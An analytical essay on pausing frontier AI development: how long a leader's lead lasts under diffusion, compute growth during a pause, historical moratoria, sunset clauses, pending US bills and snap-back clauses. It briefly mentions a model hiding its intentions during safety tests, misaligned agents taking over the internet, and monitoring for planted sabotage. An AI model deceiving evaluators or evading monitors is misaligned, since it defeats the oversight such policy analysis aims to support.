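A fixed lead time can also outlast the reason for the restraint. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If a developer gave up a grid connection because of that forecast, it would have to wait about three more years for a new connection after learning whether the forecast was right.

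Faster progress also makes a pause more useful if AI speeds up safety research. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow, and puts much of his hope in AI systems that do alignment research. Six weeks of research by these systems might achieve as much as months of human research. Whether a pause then gains more than it loses depends on whether AI speeds up safety research more than capabilities research.

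### How fast is AI improving?

The doubling times in the table reflect estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then found the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and results from the newest models suggested a doubling time closer to four months. Both estimates predate the acceleration of 2026, so even the four-month estimate may be too slow now.

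The newer evidence is about pretraining. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which records how well its base models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further cut in loss normally takes a bigger increase in compute. But the figures come from one company and leave out reinforcement learning, so they don't show that models are becoming useful seven times faster.

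AI's own share of AI research is harder to measure. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now produced most of the major AI companies' code, though they could hardly program four years earlier. Research also involves choosing experiments and interpreting them. But Amodei wrote in November that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain", and he attributes the acceleration since the summer mainly to AI's help in building its successors.

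If this feedback continues, the timing of a pause will matter as well as its length. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University models the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the second half of the improvement takes only about the last three. On average, six weeks would cover about 5% of the total improvement during the first 15 months and about 23% near the end.

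### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan argues that a leader with a six-month lead can stop for more than six months before its rival catches up, because the rival has been learning from the leader and will soon run out of things to learn from it.

The follower in the model improves in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, a. It also gains from diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G, the follower's speed is a + δG. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed:

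dG/dt = −(a + δG).

To solve this, add the constant a/δ to the gap. The sum, G + a/δ, shrinks at the steady rate δ, so after t months it is its starting value times e^(−δt). The follower catches up when the gap is zero, at which point the sum has fallen to a/δ. Writing G₀ for the gap at the halt and T* for the catch-up time,

e^(δT*) = (G₀ + a/δ) ÷ (a/δ) = 1 + δG₀/a.

Let u stand for δG₀/a, which compares the follower's gains from diffusion with those from its own research at the moment of the halt. Taking logarithms gives

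T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ.

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both were moving at a + δG₀ a month, so the lead was G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives

T* ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

This ratio is above 1 whenever there is any diffusion, and it grows with u. With a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, the ratio is 2, so u is about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9 ÷ 4.9, or 80%, of the follower's progress at the start. The value of δ is ln(4.9) ÷ 12, or about 13% a month.

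If one step is the leader's progress in its last month before the halt, the follower starts those 12 months six steps behind.

| Months since the halt | Steps behind | Follower's speed, in steps a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

By the sixth month, the follower is still almost two steps behind the leader, although a simple reading of the lead suggests it would have caught up by then. It is working as hard as before but has less to copy.

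The result depends heavily on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying, which nobody has measured. Gan takes a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. With that catch-up time, a four-month lead implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from copying, and an eight-month lead implies 58%. A follower that copied nothing would need six months to erase a six-month lead.

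A company with a shorter lead also has less time to pause before a rival catches up. At the same 13% rate of diffusion, a three-month lead would last about 3.8 months. Amodei described the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so one that paused alone would probably stay ahead for only a few months. AI-driven progress may shorten that time further, because a follower whose own models do more of its research depends less on the leader's ideas. Gan calculates that if diffusion supplied only 41% of the follower's initial progress, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months instead of 12.

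A leader that slows down can keep its lead much longer than one that stops. If it moves at speed v, the gap settles towards (v − a) ÷ δ. In the example, if the leader worked at half speed, its six-step lead would shrink to about 2.2 steps and stay there. The follower would never overtake it as long as the follower's own research ran at only a fifth of the leader's old speed. But the smaller lead would leave less time for a later halt, only about 6.8 months before the follower caught up.

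### What growing compute does to a mutual pause

Suppose the two countries agree to stop improving their models and both comply. The gap between their models stays the same, but both keep installing chips, which they can use to serve customers or study safety. If the trailing country later breaks the agreement in secret, it has more compute for catching up than it had when the agreement began.

In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so a country's research capacity doubles every year. Gan refits the model so that the follower still needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, with diffusion now closing 10.6% of the gap a month. The follower needs 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 months after two. The time doesn't fall as fast as research capacity grows, because the follower gets much of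 its progress from diffusion, which extra chips don't speed up.

The leader therefore has less and less time to notice a breach and respond. If the follower cheats at month 12 and the leader discovers it ten months later, the follower has already overtaken the leader. If the follower had cheated at the start, the leader could have discovered it ten months later and still responded in time.

Gan also works out when countries would stop being willing to keep such an agreement going. In the example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both observe, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that nobody stops in time. If the other country catches the cheater in time, the race resumes and the cheater gets 1. With p for the chance of being caught, cheating doesn't pay if

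p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

so p has to be at least 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time in which to reach that 32%, so the countries have to pay for more monitoring. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by not racing. At Gan's assumed price for monitoring, that limit is reached when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the limit comes at month 10.9.

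Closer rivals have even less time. If the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing, it catches up in 4.4 months at the start and 1.2 months after two years. At the assumed price, such a pair would never agree to pause.

All of these inputs are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs without evidence, and the 81% share of progress from diffusion in this version follows from the other assumptions. Compute also grows at a fixed rate in the model, although a long pause might discourage companies from buying chips.

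A stronger assumption is that a country loses something important when a rival overtakes it, even if it later regains the lead. Gan tests this with a follower that keeps working through a 36-month pause. The follower overtakes the paused leader, but once the leader restarts, the leader still reaches the end of the scenario first, in month 39.6. If what matters is who gets there first, the follower gained nothing decisive by cheating. But being overtaken matters a great deal if a country can use a temporary lead to do lasting harm, for example by disabling its rival's data centers.

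### Can a country slow down by more than its lead?

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises a September essay in which Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, he thinks, Chinese projects could pull ahead, gravely endangering the United States and the world. In an earlier interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead might use six months of that lead on safety, while one level with its rival would have no options.

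Carlsmith notes the same limit in his account of burning a lead, and adds that if everyone races, even to gain a lead to burn later, nobody may have much of one.

This limit creates a problem for Amodei's plan, because he wants an extra year or two for safety work. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. By Gan's formula, a rival would take longer than seven months to close a seven-month lead, but a leader that paused for that whole time would restart level with its rival. So the United States would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei wants to try both, by keeping export controls while seeking cooperation on safety.

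Gan estimates that cutting the speed of a follower's own research by a quarter, a rough stand-in for chip controls, would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, while halving diffusion would lengthen it to 14.9. A developer can reduce diffusion by protecting its secrets or keeping its best models off the market. mtslive suggests that American companies could keep their lead by slowing the release of new capabilities much more than their internal work.

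Some critics think the lead is too vague to set any limit. Bauschard asks whether it means benchmark scores, cyberattack skills, robots or the number of factories using AI, since China might be ahead in some and behind in others, and whether an advantage would last beyond the next model release. This is a fair objection to treating seven months as a precise allowance, but a weaker one to the general point, because a country that stops while its rival continues will eventually fall behind on most of these measures.

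Others think the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei's November argument for this view. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the safety rules now under discussion would use up perhaps 1–2%. If compute doubles every six months, a tenfold advantage equals about 20 months of growth, and 2% equals about five days.

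That comparison supports testing and reporting rules better than it supports a pause. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models, but a tenfold compute advantage has produced a capability lead shorter than 20 months. A country that stopped training would use up that shorter lead.

The case for slowing by the whole lead also depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. In Gan's scenario, if it can, the chance of catastrophe is 80% when both countries race at full speed. The risk falls to 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research, and to 27% if both countries pause for that long. If the first to finish can't end the danger from the other's AI, the race carries a 99% risk, and the leader's solitary pause only reduces it to 94% because the follower carries on with weaker safeguards.

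The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. Gan tested a cap on monthly risk, which slows development most near the end, when the models are most dangerous. The cap made the leader's own AI safer but raised the overall risk from 80% to 97%, because the follower caught up just as both were reaching the highest capability.

### Coming back from behind

Diffusion also helps a developer that has fallen behind, though Gan's model leaves out this effect for the leader. Suppose a developer returns from a long pause six steps behind a rival that advances one step a month. Its own research is as fast as the rival's, and learning from the rival closes 13% of the gap each month, so the gap halves about every five months. Without copying, the gap would be permanent, as it was for the developer that paused for ten months and came back seven months behind.

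Copying alone never closes the gap completely, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows. To catch up fully, the returning developer has to do research faster than its rival. If its own research is 20% faster, *a* in the catch-up formula is the difference in speed, 0.2 steps a month, and catching up takes about 12 months. Without diffusion, it would take 30. This fits the record of Meta and xAI, which came within months of the frontier but found it much harder to take the lead and keep it.

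But the returning developer may learn less from its rival than the rival learned from it, because a rival that has just taken the lead has a strong reason to keep its methods secret. Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models, which would help an American company that had fallen behind them, but they could stop publishing.

A returning developer's other advantage is that it can restart with more compute than it had when it stopped. The table applies the assumptions of Gan's scenario to a developer that halts at the start of the 18-month climb, keeps adding chips during the halt, and then returns the usual half of its compute to research.

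| Length of pause | Time needed afterwards | How late it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | On time |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

The developer recovers more than half of a 12-month pause, but less if compute grows more slowly. If compute doubled every nine months, about the rate Bogaart and colleagues found for new capacity, and the work would still take 18 months without a pause, the developer would finish about 6.7 months late.

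A developer that starts a year late can use the compute it gains during the delay for safety or to catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that this developer would have four times as much compute as before, so it could repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its total. That would free three-eighths of its compute for safety research or customers, but every milestone would still come a full year late. Using the compute to catch up would shorten the delay, but it would pack 18 months of improvement into 11, leaving people less time to find problems with each model before the next one arrives.

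A developer that also stopped adding chips during a 12-month pause would make up none of the lost time. If its compute began to grow again only after the pause, it would need the full 18 months from then and would finish a year late.

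## Do temporary restrictions end when they are supposed to?

A restrained developer can't start recovering until the restraint ends, and if the restraint is a law, politicians decide when it ends. Some temporary restrictions have ended within months, while others have run for years or never ended. Temporary restrictions tend to end promptly when they have a clear end condition and influential people want to meet it.

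### Why lifting a restriction is harder than imposing it

If Congress capped the size of AI training runs, developers that had kept their chips could resume larger runs as soon as Congress repealed the cap. But repeal would need the House, the Senate and usually the president's signature, and 41 of the 100 senators can normally block a bill. A cap that needed 60 senators to pass could therefore survive with the support of only 41. If the law had a sunset clause, which makes it expire on a set date unless Congress renews it, 41 senators opposed to the cap could normally end it by blocking renewal.

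Regulations can be durable too. In 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled that an agency has to give good reasons for withdrawing a rule, just as it does for adopting one. A new administration that wants to withdraw a rule may have to spend years collecting evidence and defending the withdrawal in court.

A restriction also shifts the burden of proof. Its supporters had to show that the activity was dangerous, but whoever wants to lift it has to show that the activity is safe, perhaps without being free to try it. Officials who lift a restriction too early are easy to blame if an accident follows, while few people notice the benefits lost if they lift it too late.

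Some people also come to depend on the restriction. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would make the largest AI developers hire licensed outside firms to check their safety practices. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), congressional auditors would report every year on whether these firms were independent of the AI industry. But the firms would get income from the law, so they would have a reason to oppose its repeal. Developers that had already paid to comply might also want to keep it, since it would burden new competitors.

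A temporary restriction can quickly become permanent, as Germany's nuclear moratorium did. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, the German government shut the country's seven oldest reactors for three months. None restarted, and by that summer parliament had voted to close every German reactor by the end of 2022. The last one closed in April 2023. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and an earlier phase-out plan, so the moratorium was not the only cause of the closures.

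### Three scientific and technical moratoria

| Restriction | Stated end condition | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Better evidence about the hazards, or ways to contain them | July 1974 | February 1975, for most experiments | 7 months |
| US funding of gain-of-function research on three kinds of virus | A new federal policy | October 2014 | December 2017 | 38 months |
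| Civil supersonic flight over US land | None | April 1973 | The president ordered its repeal in June 2025 | At least 52 years |

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms), such as inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. Scientists at that meeting, held at Asilomar in California, agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The pause was voluntary, the people who had asked for it wanted to get back to work, and they had planned from the start when to review it.

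The rules and oversight that replaced the pause lasted much longer. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued formal safety rules in 1976 and began relaxing them two years later, as experience eased early fears. But it kept its advisory committee on recombinant DNA, created in 1974, until 2019, when it renamed the committee and gave it a different job. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, also imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, but did not lift it for seven months.

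Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. After a series of laboratory accidents in 2014, the White House stopped federal funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses until the government had a new policy, but set no deadline for producing one. An advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, and the health department adopted a policy 19 months later, ending a 38-month pause. The department approved the first two bird flu projects under the new rules the following year, so those researchers waited longer. In May 2025 President Trump again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, until officials had written a stricter policy.

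The supersonic ban, which was never meant to be temporary, shows what can happen to a restriction with no end condition. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted it because of sonic booms but wrote it as a limit on speed. Manufacturers couldn't escape it by building quieter aircraft, so they had little reason to pay for quieter designs. Congress had already stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, so no large American company had a product to lobby for.

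In January 2025 the start-up Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. That June, an order from Trump gave the FAA 180 days to repeal its ban on civilian supersonic flight over land, and until June 2027, 54 years after the ban began, to finish a permanent noise standard. The order didn't end the ban by itself, because the FAA has to change its own rules.

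A cap on training compute has the same weakness as the speed limit. It restricts an input, so the cap would still apply to a developer that found a much safer way to train a large model. A limit that depended on safety tests would be easier to satisfy and therefore easier to end, provided that the tests worked.

### What usually happens to sunset clauses

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in the United States in 1976, and within about five years roughly three dozen states had laws that closed agencies on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. Legislatures renewed most agencies, often with changes. Those that closed were mainly small, such as boards that licensed minor occupations. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, largely because the reviews took a lot of time and led to few important closures.

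Congress has made some temporary laws permanent and let others expire. It created a tax credit for research in 1981, due to expire in 1985, then extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. In 2006 it made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance powers that were about to expire. But its ten-year ban on assault weapons ended on schedule in 2004 because supporters couldn't get it renewed.

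These examples suggest that a sunset clause ends a measure only if the people who want it to end are better organised than those who want to keep it. Businesses lobbied for the tax credit, and security agencies wanted to keep their powers. The gun ban had determined opponents. An AI restriction would probably be more like the gun ban, since the companies it held back would be rich and would only have to block the renewal. A sunset clause would therefore be a real limit on an AI restriction, but the restriction might lapse while the danger remained.

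### Could an AI pause become permanent?

Some people fear that a pause would become indefinite if developers had to prove a new model safe before resuming. Developers might never be able to prove this, because a model could hide its intentions during the tests. Even without deception, testers would need about three million tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that a model does something harmful in fewer than one task in a million.

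The pause could also give people reasons to extend it. A longer pause would create a larger overhang and a bigger jump in capability when it ended, so a cautious government might keep postponing the end. People who wanted to protect jobs, or who disliked AI for other reasons, would have their own motives for keeping the ban.

The reply is that too many powerful people would want a pause to end. AI companies would lose income, armed forces would worry about rivals, and any country that resumed first could gain a great deal. In June 2026 the US government lifted its own order against Anthropic's Fable 5 after 18 days. Companies that call for restraint also protect their freedom to operate. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop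 the release of a dangerous model. (Hashim regards this as business interests winning out over safety concerns.)

Falling training costs would also weaken a long pause. If the cost of training a given model falls threefold a year, one that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years, and a government would have to watch thousands of possible developers instead of a handful. A pause that governments can't enforce won't last, at least for those willing to break it. Opponents of a long pause therefore partly contradict themselves when they argue both that it would never end and that no government could enforce it without extreme surveillance. A ban could still bind law-abiding companies for years after others had stopped obeying it.

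The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. Military pressure ended the halt in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within two weeks. In 1963 the three countries agreed to a narrower ban, and none of them has tested in the atmosphere since. That ban has lasted because it let their armed forces keep testing underground.

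For AI, this suggests that a complete halt to training would come under pressure almost at once. A ban on one activity, such as fully automated AI research, might last much longer if companies could still train and sell models by other means. But those companies would stay rich enough to keep lobbying against it, whereas the supersonic ban lasted partly because no strong industry was left to fight it.

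### End conditions in the bills before Congress

In late 2026, members of Congress had three main bills that would let the government block dangerous AI models, but none had become law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the clearest limits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model, or its use, after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines by harms such as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing.

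*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require each order to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary could also write an order to apply only while particular safeguards were missing. The Secretary would have to lift each order once the developer met the conditions or the risk had passed.

These expiry dates would matter only if renewal were in doubt. If the Secretary renews a 90-day order with the same probability, r, each time, the order lasts 90 ÷ (1 − r) days on average, which is about six months if r is 50% and about two and a half years if r is 90%. Even without a renewal, a provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days, or nearly four and a half months. If the orders stopped all of a company's frontier work, that would be long enough to erase a three-month lead over a close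 rival.

The limits apply to emergency orders. Trahan's summary of the July version gives no expiry date for the bill's other duties, such as annual audits and reports of dangerous incidents. But the bill might lose much of its reach even if nobody repeals it, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As training methods improve, fewer of the most capable models may exceed that threshold. Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations. The bill would let officials raise the threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it.

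Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have stopped states from adding certain rules of their own, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three bills would now override stronger state laws. An earlier draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sunset clause in that draft protected states' power to regulate, so the end of the block could have led to more restrictions on developers.

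The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors published as an outline in November, would go further by letting CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, Hashim and colleagues report. An agency can loosen such limits without a vote in Congress, though it would still have to defend the change. Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so a law passed in early 2027 would start to pace development in the second half of 2028. The emergency power to stop models would begin almost immediately. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would apply when a model posed a "serious and immediate danger", which at least implies a condition for lifting an order.

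Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, so the restriction on each model would last until the government approved it. If officials do nothing, a model restricted by one of the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders becomes available again, but a model awaiting approval under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's stays off the market. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law, making it harder for a later president to drop.

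OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules would let a developer release a model if the government hadn't finished evaluating it by a set deadline. But the evaluations rely on methods that don't exist yet, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Until those methods exist, a deadline would let developers release models without a proper test, and a licensing rule without a deadline could delay their release indefinitely.

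The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal testing programme to give lawmakers evidence for their decisions. It also has a review date. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for overseeing advanced AI, which could include licensing or a new agency, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophe from superintelligence, welcomes this as planning for a permanent framework. A review of that kind is more likely to extend a restriction than to end it.

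## How can restraint be designed so that it can be undone?

Designers of a restraint can prepare for its end in two ways. They can include a snap-back clause, which quickly restores the earlier situation if a party breaks the agreement. They can also let the parties keep capacity hedges, which are resources such as power rights or staff held ready during the restraint. A party needs both to restart, because the clause gives it permission and the hedges give it the means.

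### The snap-back clause in the Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. If Iran cheated, Russia or China could normally have vetoed any attempt by the UN Security Council to bring its sanctions back. Resolution 2231, which gave the deal legal force, got round this with an unusual procedure. Its full text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), and the steps are:

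1. A country in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another.
2. Any Council member can then propose a resolution to keep the sanctions relief in place. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. They don't apply retroactively to contracts that companies signed legitimately in the meantime.

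The process stops if the country that complained reports within the 30 days that the problem is solved.

Under the snapback provision of the Iran nuclear deal, the UN Security Council would vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a veto would bring the sanctions back. Sievers and Daws (2015) explain in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact* that all five permanent members would ordinarily have had to agree before sanctions could return, but the provision let any one of them force their return. Germany, which has no veto, could start the process but needed others to vote the resolution down.

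John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, objected that other countries could use the same kind of snap-back clause to get around an American veto. Sievers and Daws reply that any permanent member could have vetoed Resolution 2231, and could veto any similar clause in future. The parties therefore have to agree on a snap-back clause at the start, before anyone is accused of cheating.

The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, the United States argued that Resolution 2231 gave it a fixed right to do so, which it kept after leaving the non-binding deal. The remaining parties disagreed, and the UN Secretary-General declined to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

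France, Germany and the United Kingdom succeeded in restoring the sanctions on Iran in 2025. By then Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, although the deal allowed only 3.67%. The three governments notified the Security Council on 28 August. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that the resolution won only four of the 15 votes on 19 September. The sanctions returned on 27 September. The clause that allowed this would have expired on 18 October, so the three governments had to use it before then.

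China, Iran and Russia consider the result void. According to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), they argue that the three European countries had broken their own commitments and hadn't exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. The Europeans reply that they started that procedure in January 2020. The Europeans have the stronger case on the wording, since the resolution only "encourages" countries to use the deal's procedures first and has no rule about complaints from a country that is itself in breach.

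The sanctions are formally back in force, but the Council has struggled to monitor them. It needs consensus to appoint the experts who would report violations, and the Council went a year without agreeing on any, as Nichols reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026). In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the experts' mandate. Iran's nuclear programme didn't return to its earlier state either. Inspectors have been unable to verify its stockpile of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

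A snap-back clause would be easier to carry out in an AI agreement than in a sanctions deal. Sanctions work only if other countries enforce them, but a country released from a limit on training can start training on its own. The drafters would still have to avoid the disputes that arose over Iran, by specifying whether a party that has left or broken the agreement can complain and whether it has to try another procedure first. The clause should also last as long as the limits it protects. In the Iran deal, the clause would have lapsed in 2025, while the main limit on enrichment ran until 2031.

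### The escalator clause of 1936

A clause can also loosen a limit without ending the whole agreement. In the London Naval Treaty of 1936, Britain, France and the United States agreed to build no battleship above 35,000 tons or with guns larger than 14 inches. Because Japan had walked out of the talks, the treaty included an escalator clause. If a country outside the treaty exceeded the limits, the parties could exceed them too, as far as their security required, after notifying and consulting each other. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan hadn't accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937.

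Japan refused the gun limit. In early 1938 it also refused to answer questions about reports that it was building larger ships, and by the end of June the three governments had raised the tonnage limit to 45,000. Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons, the previous November.

Changing the rule took a few months, but building the ships took years. The *Iowa*, the first American battleship designed to the new limit, entered service in February 1943, 14 months after the *Yamato*. The Americans could change their guns much faster because they had prepared for it. They had designed the turrets of the *North Carolina* so that three 16-inch guns could replace four 14-inch ones, and they made the switch in 1937. Britain needed its new ships sooner, had already ordered 14-inch guns, and was stuck with them. (The American hedge was incomplete, since the *North Carolina*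 kept armour designed to stop 14-inch shells.)

### Notice periods

A country may also want to leave an agreement that nobody has broken. Most arms treaties allow this after a notice period. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists notice periods of 90 days for the Chemical Weapons Convention and a year for the Outer Space Treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months, and the United States left it in June 2002 after giving notice in December 2001.

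Notice of withdrawal gives the remaining parties time to prepare, so the notice period should be at least as long as their restart time. If they need four months to return to full-scale training, a 90-day notice period gives the departing country a head start of about a month. An agreement also needs a rule for suspended notices. North Korea gave three months' notice of leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended it with one day to go, and claimed in 2003 that it needed to wait only one more day.

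### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Each country declared its own halt, and there were no inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. A programme of that size takes months to prepare, and Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July, while the test-ban talks were still going on, that testing would resume.

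The United States carried out a small underground test on 15 September, but it didn't test in the atmosphere again until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet announcement. The delay was partly due to President Kennedy's reluctance to decide, and partly because the country had let much of its organisation for testing in the Pacific run down. Kennedy said in March 1962 that a free society couldn't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen, or keep its laboratories on standby until somebody broke an agreement.

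To win Senate support for the 1963 treaty, which still allowed underground tests, Kennedy accepted four safeguards that the military had asked for. The United States would continue a vigorous underground testing programme, maintain laboratories good enough to keep its scientists, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect other countries' tests. The underground programme largely solved the problem Kennedy had described, because it gave the scientists real work. The government kept Johnston Atoll in the Pacific available for atmospheric testing until Congress stopped funding the readiness programme in 1993.

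### A package for a six-month AI slowdown

Suppose two countries agree to a six-month slowdown. No company may add chips, and none may start or continue a training run above a set size. One company has paused a large run. It also has a new 250-megawatt building that is ready except for its chips, which have just arrived but have not been installed. By Epoch AI's estimates, the chips cost $7.5 billion and everything else $3.5 billion.

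The table sets out a package of hedges for this company. It reuses earlier assumptions about interest, electricity and the five-year life of chips. The two-month installation, the terms of the option and the number of researchers are new assumptions.

| What the company keeps | Restart time | Restart time without the hedge | Cost over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint of the paused run, with its chips rented out on 30-day contracts | About a month | Until customers' longer contracts end | Small, since the rent covers most of it |
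| The new building, with its chips in storage | 2 months | A year or more, if it cancelled the chips | $750 million in lost chip value and $120 million in interest |
| The power contract | Days | About 4 years | $53 million in minimum payments |
| An option on another $5 billion of chips | 3 months | A year or more | $250 million, for a 5% fee |
| 300 capability researchers, moved to safety work | Days to weeks | Months of hiring | $150 million in pay |

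The total is about $1.3 billion, or about 7% of what Anthropic would spend on compute in six months at its third-quarter rate. The company's existing research would return to its former level about a month after the slowdown ended. The new building would open six months late, a delay no longer than the slowdown.

The option lets the company buy chips at an agreed price without obliging it to. The option's cost is the least certain figure in the table, because a supplier that can sell everything it makes might charge far more than 5% or refuse altogether. The chips in storage are the largest cost. The company could avoid most of that cost if the agreement let it use the chips only to serve customers, but inspectors would then have to check how it used them.

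The governments also need dates and conditions for resuming. They could hold reviews after two and four months, at which inspectors report whether everyone has complied and whether companies have met the safety conditions. The safety conditions might be that outside testers have failed to steal a model's weights and that monitoring catches an agreed share of planted sabotage attempts. If every company met the conditions early, the slowdown would end early. At the four-month review, the governments could also let companies install stored chips without switching them on, so new buildings could open as soon as the slowdown ended.

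The limits would end after six months unless both governments voted to extend them to a new date. The vote would be on whether to continue, as in Resolution 2231, so either government could end the slowdown alone. The drawback is that the slowdown might end before companies met the safety conditions.

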